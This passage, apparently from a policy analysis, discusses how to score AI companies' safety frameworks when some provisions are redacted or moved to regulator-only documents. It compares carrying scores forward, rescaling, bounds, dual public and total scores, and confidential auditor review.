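**Carrying the old score forward** requires good evidence that the provision didn't change when it was moved, and it becomes harder to justify with every revision that outsiders can't read. Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times in just over seven months, so a score carried forward for a year could easily be out of date.

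**Rescaling** divides the 48 visible points by the 85 available, which gives 56.5%. This implicitly assumes that the hidden items also earned 56.5% of their 15 points, or about 8.5. They earned 80% before, so the score falls by 3.5 points even though nobody has observed any change in strength. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the old score too. The visible items earned 48 of 85 points both times, so the change is zero, but only for those items.

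Rescaling also raises a company's score when the company hides its weakest provisions, just as it does when the company deletes them. If the hidden items had scored zero, hiding them would raise the score from 60% to 60 ÷ 85, or 70.6%.

**Bounds** require the weakest assumption. The lower bound counts the hidden items as zero and the upper bound gives them full marks, so the true score lies between 48 and 63 if the coders scored the visible items correctly. The midpoint, 55.5, isn't a best estimate, because the calculation gives no reason to think it more likely than any other value in that range.

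Bounds may be too wide to answer the reader's question. A company whose fully public framework scores 55 could be stronger or weaker than this one. The problem gets worse if the same items stay hidden for two waves. If the visible score rises from 48 to 50, the hidden items could have lost or gained up to 15 points, so the total change could be anything from −13 to +17.

Scorers can use public evidence to narrow the range. If a company publishes a summary of the hidden provisions, the summary alone would earn 5 points, and the full text can't be weaker than the summary, the bounds become 53 to 63. Scorers can also split provisions into parts. If a company promises to stop deployment when a model reaches a threshold but redacts the threshold, scorers can still score the required action, the responsible person, the discretion and the exceptions, and use bounds only for the trigger.

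### Whether hidden commitments deserve credit

The argument for scoring unpublished commitments as zero is that companies publish frameworks so that outsiders can hold them accountable. A journalist can't quote a provision that only the company and its regulator have read, and outsiders will find it hard to assess an employee's warning that the company violated it. The company can also weaken the provision without the public noticing. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies with strong internal practices, but they chose criteria covering what they think companies should document publicly. They also acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but argue that this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

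Incentives support this position too. If companies could earn credit for commitments that nobody can inspect, they would have little reason to publish any.

But a zero can understate how bound the company is. If the AI Office has a company's full EU framework, officials can read its commitments and ask whether it has kept them. A reader who sees the score fall by 12 points would probably conclude that the company had dropped some commitments, when its obligations may be the same as before.

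Some secrecy is also sensible, because publishing certain details could help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute reported in November 2025 that Meta withholds details of how someone could carry out its threat scenarios. Anthropic shared its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organizations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A score shouldn't encourage companies to publish such details.

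The value of a regulator's copy depends on whether anyone uses it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and media reports will rarely help enforce a passage that the public can't read. The argument for giving credit is therefore stronger for a document that the AI Office holds than for a passage redacted in California, but even in the EU it depends on officials checking what they receive.

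### Separate scores for public and total bindingness

The two sides are partly answering different questions, so scorers could publish two numbers. A public score would measure what outsiders can hold the company to, and a total score would measure everything the company has committed itself to, whoever can read it. Here is how they would work in the example, assuming that any move to another public document left the wording and scope unchanged:

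| What happened to the 12 points | Public score | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| The company deleted the provisions | 48 | 48 |
| It moved them to another public document | 60 | 60 |
| It moved them to a document for regulators | 48 | 48 to 63 |
| It redacted them | 48 | 48 to 63 |

Reporting both a public score and a total score is clearly better than reporting a single score. Readers can distinguish a deleted provision from one moved to a confidential document, and the company gets no public credit for text that the public can't read. The public score can also be tracked exactly over time, while the total score shows how much of a fall might only reflect provisions being moved out of public view.

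The two scores still don't show whether a provision was moved to a regulator's document or redacted, so the table needs a note on who holds the full text. If scorers don't know whether a company deleted a provision or hid it, they can't honestly report a total of 48 and have to use the range until they find out.

Scorers also should not add points because a provision is legally binding or deduct them because it is voluntary. The score measures the wording, and a sentence that says a company "may" consult outside experts requires almost nothing, even in a document that a state can enforce. Scorers can show legal status separately, with a label such as "voluntary" or "legally required" beside the score.

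### Confidential checking by an auditor

An independent auditor could narrow the range by scoring the full text with the same codebook and publishing only the scores. If the hidden items still earned 12 points, the total would be 60. If the auditor reported only that no hidden item had become weaker, the range would still narrow from 48–63 to 60–63.

Anthropic has set out a procedure for outside review of redactions in its Risk Reports, though not in the policy itself. Reviewers with relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic receive a version with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. They publish their view of whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report.

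However, the review is mandatory only if a report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted", and Anthropic's leaders and oversight bodies decide whether a report meets those conditions. A scorer would need a review of every hidden provision in every wave, whatever the model's abilities. Current practice falls short of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standardized external audits of whether developers comply with their frameworks.

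An auditor may apply different standards from the usual coders, so the auditor should score the visible items too. If the auditor gives those items 52 points and the usual coders give them 48, the auditor is more lenient, and the auditor's 12 points for the hidden items are probably too high as well.

The public also needs some assurance that the company showed the auditor the real document. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Zhu recorded hashes for public frameworks, and the same method works for confidential ones. If a court or regulator later released the document, anyone could check whether it was the version the auditor had scored.
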